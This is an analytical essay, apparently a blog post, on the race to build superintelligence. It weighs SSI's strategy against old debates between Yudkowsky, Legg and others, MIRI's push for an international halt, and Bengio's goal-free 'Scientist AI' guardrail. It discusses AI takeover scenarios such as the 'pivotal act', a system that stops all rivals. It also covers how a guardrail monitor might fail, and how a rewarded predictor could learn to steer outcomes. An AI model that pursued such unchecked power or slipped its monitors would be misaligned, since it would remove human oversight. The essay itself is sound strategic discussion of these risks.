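The belief that nobody can stop the race was also more reasonable in 2013, when hardly anyone in power was trying to. henryaj notes in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that the leaders of nearly every frontier lab now want a multilateral agreement to slow or pause development. SSI can therefore no longer argue that its rivals are uninterested in slowing down, though it can still argue that the race will go on, because those leaders have only proposed limits and have not accepted any.

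### What the winner would settle

Yudkowsky originally expected a single seed AI to outgrow everything else, so finishing second would be worthless. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes his early estimate that humanity had at most a 30% chance of survival. His most realistic date for the seed AI was 2020, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He asked whether readers could see why he was "not being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept". A danger of believing in a decisive race is that almost any AI that arrives in time starts to look good enough if losing means extinction.

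MIRI later proposed a more limited role for the winner of the race. By 2017, it wanted a trustworthy project to build an AI just capable enough to perform a "pivotal act", a single intervention that would end the race by preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

In *Winning arms races*, Gwern asks what a winner would do with a lead. Suppose the United States demonstrates an AGI and China begins a crash programme that will catch up in a year. The United States could try to sabotage Chinese computers, seek United Nations approval for air strikes, share the technology, or just enjoy a year of rapid growth. Gwern sees little point in winning without having decided which of these to do. SSI has not said what it would do with a lead, and it is hard to imagine a company of about 50 people disabling Google's data centres. Unless its system improved extremely fast, a lead of a few months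 would give SSI a valuable product and some influence, but not control of the future.

Sutskever told Patel that several superintelligences would most likely appear "roughly at the same time", and that they could be very powerful if they ran on a continent-sized computer cluster. His hopes therefore depend on the first several all having good values.

That is a demanding condition. If each of the first five systems independently has a 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that all five are is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Suppose SSI builds one of the five and raises its own chance to 99%. The chance for all five goes up to only 65%. But if SSI gives its method to the other four and they reach 99% as well, the figure is 95%. (If SSI instead adds a sixth system to the original five, the figure drops slightly below 59%, because there is one more that could go wrong.)

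Laboratories that use similar methods might all make the same mistake, so real failures would not be independent. Sutskever's condition may also be too strict, because several good systems might be able to restrain a bad one. Still, a small laboratory could probably do much more good by sharing a way to make AI safe than by building one safe AI, and SSI's secrecy is at odds with such sharing.

### Legg and Yudkowsky on losing the race

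The best early debate about building first took place in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias in which Yudkowsky (2008) explained why he had stopped planning to write the AI's code. In late 2002 he had looked back at his 1997 proposals and realised they would have been deadly if anyone had carried them out. He decided he should have refused to go on until he knew it was safe, just as nobody should step where there may be a landmine, however clever the arguments for doing so. He thought AGI researchers could vividly imagine a rival beating them, but not a mistake of their own that killed everyone.

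Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, replied that this plan was risky in practice. He thought that someone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it before building would probably not be the first to build AGI.

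Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered that there was no point in getting there faster unless the plan led somewhere good. Yudkowsky agreed. He wrote that "do the right thing" was not a module that programmers could add to a finished AI, and that the problem was equally hard no matter how much time anyone had. He called it "pass-fail," meaning that doing better than others would not be enough.

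Legg was not persuaded, and thought the institute's work was unlikely to affect the future because it was one small group among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. A commenter called pdf23ds wrote that if Legg was right about that, "then we're all doomed". Most AI researchers Legg talked to thought that worrying about AGI safety was nuts. Legg preferred a machine that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would, and wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI".

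Legg and Nesov disagreed mainly about whether safety comes in degrees. If a bit more care makes survival a bit more likely, Legg's advice is clearly right. But if very few designs are safe, and a nearly right one is as deadly as a badly wrong one, a bit more care is worth nothing. Nesov partly agreed with Legg, saying that a plan with a known 1% chance of success would be worth trying if disaster were otherwise 99.9% certain. But he doubted that people who hadn't solved the problem could know that their chance was really 1%.

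Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, proposed that a careful group should work on safety until the last moment at which it could still start building and beat its competitors. This is sensible, but it requires knowing how close the competitors are. Frontier labs keep their best models private for a while and SSI keeps everything private, so each of them has to guess, and a group that overestimates how close its competitors are will start building too early. Carl Shulman, a researcher in the same discussion, thought that cutting precautions to beat someone more reckless could be justified in principle, but that the argument goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way.

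Legg was right that the institute would not be first. That doesn't show Yudkowsky was wrong about what it takes to survive, because nobody has yet built the kind of AI they were discussing.

SSI's founders may not know of this debate, but their plan shares something with each side. Like Legg, Sutskever wants to work on safety and capability together. The founders' promise to "scale in peace" sounds more like Yudkowsky, who wrote that researchers could not see what the problem demanded until they stopped thinking about their rivals and the time pressure. But the founders also promise to go as fast as possible, which is hard to explain if they have really stopped thinking about their rivals.

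### Who counts as careful?

Almost everyone who starts an AI laboratory claims to be careful. Yudkowsky observed in *What I Think, If Not Why* that good intentions are common and easy to have, and he wanted to judge projects by how seriously they tackled the difficult technical work. Outsiders cannot see SSI's work, so they have little reason to rank it above or below its rivals by that test.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early ideas about digital money, went further in the 2025 essay *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He thinks MIRI's plan to build a world-altering Friendly AI was a bad strategy even given what people knew at the time, and he had argued against it since 2004. He worries most about "illegible" safety problems, which are obscure or easy enough to overlook that the people in charge may launch an AI without solving them. A small team is especially likely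 to miss such problems. He would have preferred to buy time and to increase the number of exceptionally able people who could work on these problems, through methods such as embryo selection.

One respondent defended a conditional version of MIRI's plan, arguing that nobody should build an AGI, but that if someone will anyway, it might be right for a group that really knows how to align one to build it first. Wei Dai objected that people tend to see themselves as good and careful and others as evil or reckless. Each group can therefore decide that it is the one that should build first.

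The respondent also pointed out that amateurs often have too much faith in their own encryption, yet an expert can still know that a system is secure in certain respects. Wei Dai accepted the comparison and used it against MIRI. Cryptographers trust a system after many researchers have tried to break it in public for years. He would be more comfortable with an AGI that had survived scrutiny by thousands of excellent researchers, but a project that needs speed and secrecy can't allow that much scrutiny. He had once asked Yudkowsky how anyone else would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team. In a comment on the 2008 post, Lara Foster had similarly asked how Yudkowsky would know that the experts checking his work were not yes-men.

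This is probably the most damaging objection to SSI as well. Its staff may be exceptionally good, but they all chose to work for Sutskever, and few outsiders see what they do. Yudkowsky at least named a standard. When Samantha Atkins asked in 2008 whether he expected to be 100% certain, he replied that he wanted a precise statement of Friendliness and a mathematical proof that the AI's initial design satisfied it, assuming the chips worked properly. Such a proof may be impossible for a neural network, but other people could have checked it.

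### One competitor more

People worried about AI's risks have founded several AI companies. Legg helped to start DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Sutskever then left OpenAI to start SSI. Each lab gave the others another competitor. henryaj wonders whether being right about AI led effective altruists, who took its risks seriously early on, to help build it.

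A new laboratory can make the world less safe even if it is more careful than all the others. Suppose that without SSI, the first superintelligence has a 50% chance of turning out well. SSI then joins the race with a 5% chance of winning, and its system would have an 80% chance of turning out well. If the other laboratories don't change their behavior, the overall chance of a good outcome rises to 51.5%. But if they hurry because of SSI, and the chance that their systems turn out well falls from 50% to 48%, the overall chance drops to 49.6%. When a company is unlikely to win, even a small effect on the other laboratories can outweigh the benefit of its extra care, because one of them will probably build the first superintelligence.

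Nobody knows how large that effect is for SSI. The company has released nothing for rivals to copy or beat, so it has probably sped up the race less than a lab that launches a new model every few months, which is a real advantage of the straight shot. But SSI has also raised roughly $8 billion, which has increased demand for chips, and a successful launch could start the scramble that Sutskever predicts. Much also depends on what its researchers would otherwise be doing. SSI may have slowed the leaders slightly if they would be making OpenAI's models more powerful, but it has made things worse if they would be working only on safety.

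### Who gave SSI permission?

Even a very careful builder would risk the lives of people who never agreed to it. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised an early form of this objection in *SIAI critique*. The Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* had argued that any regulations Congress adopted would be unworkable. It also called regulation unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard replied that history shows "the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals". He expected rich and powerful people to try to use the singularity to their own advantage, and thought the public would need political movements and democratic government to protect itself.

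Sutskever made a similar argument in September 2017, when Musk wanted control of OpenAI's planned commercial arm. He wrote to Musk that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. SSI should now explain to the public how its own structure addresses that concern, because Sutskever seems to have the final word there and no outside body represents anyone else.

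An American company needs a government licence to build a nuclear power station, however good its engineers are, but SSI needs no licence to train a superintelligence. SSI could answer that no other laboratory has one either, and that waiting for permission would leave the work to people who don't ask for it. That may justify starting work, but it wouldn't justify refusing to let outsiders review the result. Sutskever told Reuters that the decision to release a human-level AI might not be the company's alone, but he didn't say who else would decide.

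Scott Alexander is less worried about who wins. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he treats victory for the good guys as only the second-best outcome. He doubts that even a dictator would have much reason to oppress people after an aligned AI had transformed the world, since nobody could revolt. This is not very reassuring, because people who cannot revolt also cannot do anything if the winner is cruel or merely wrong about what they want.

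In the discussion of Wei Dai's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to describing MIRI's old plan as a takeover of the world. His objection is understandable, since the plan's supporters wanted to prevent a catastrophe and had no wish to rule. But an AI that kept every government and company from building a rival would have enormous power, and no voter would have approved it.

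### MIRI's answer: stop everyone

MIRI no longer wants to build a superintelligence, and it doesn't want anyone else to. After concluding that its research had largely failed, it decided in 2023 to put policy and public communication ahead of technical work. Its main goal is an agreement among the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand far more about how to control it. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title makes no exception for builders who put safety first.

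MIRI would presumably tell SSI that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that a careful team's mistake would kill as many people as a careless team's. SSI could reply that governments may never agree to a halt, and that MIRI has no technical plan if they don't. Both arguments have some force. A treaty would need inspectors who could find large clusters of chips, and it would become harder to enforce as better algorithms let developers use fewer chips. But an international halt looks less far-fetched now that AI companies themselves are asking for limits.

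A halt would also hurt SSI more than its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling their existing models, while SSI would have nothing to sell. Its investors therefore have an unusually strong reason to hope that such an agreement fails.

### Bengio's answer: an AI without goals

In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. It is developing a different kind of AI, which he calls "Scientist AI". The system is meant to understand the world and make predictions, with honest estimates of its own uncertainty, but to have no goals and take no actions.

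Developers could use such a system as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was above a set threshold. To keep the system from developing goals during training, LawZero does not want to reward it for what its predictions cause in the world. Otherwise it might learn to make predictions that bring about the rewarded results.

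Bengio would probably object to Sutskever's hope for an AI that cares about sentient life, because caring about something means having a goal. If the training goes slightly wrong, a powerful agent ends up with the wrong goal, whereas a system without goals should only make a bad prediction. Sutskever could reply that such a system, used as a guardrail, must be good enough to judge an agent that may be smarter than it is, and that it doesn't protect anyone from a developer who leaves it out. Someone could also turn a very good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would work best and carrying out the answer.

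LawZero had raised a little over $35 million by August 2025, while SSI has raised more than 200 times as much. Early in 2026, LawZero had about 30 employees and a letter of intent from the Canadian government for further funding, with more than $100 million reportedly under discussion. It expects to spend most of its money on compute, so it may eventually face some of the pressures that changed the commercial laboratories. But it has no shareholders, and its board includes a former justice of California's Supreme Court as well as AI researchers. This gives people outside the field some say in what LawZero does, although it isn't a public mandate.

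On 8 October 2026, Bengio urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier AI companies. The natural reply is Legg's argument from 2008 that if the first powerful AGI will come from one of those companies, somebody careful should be there to make it safer. Whether that works depends on how much careful employees can change, and Leike's experience at OpenAI suggests that it can be very little.

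Sutskever left a frontier lab long before Bengio's appeal, but he left to pursue the same technology. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to SSI today keeps access to a good deal of computing power and continues helping to build a superintelligence, while one who moves to LawZero gives up most of that access and stops helping to build one.
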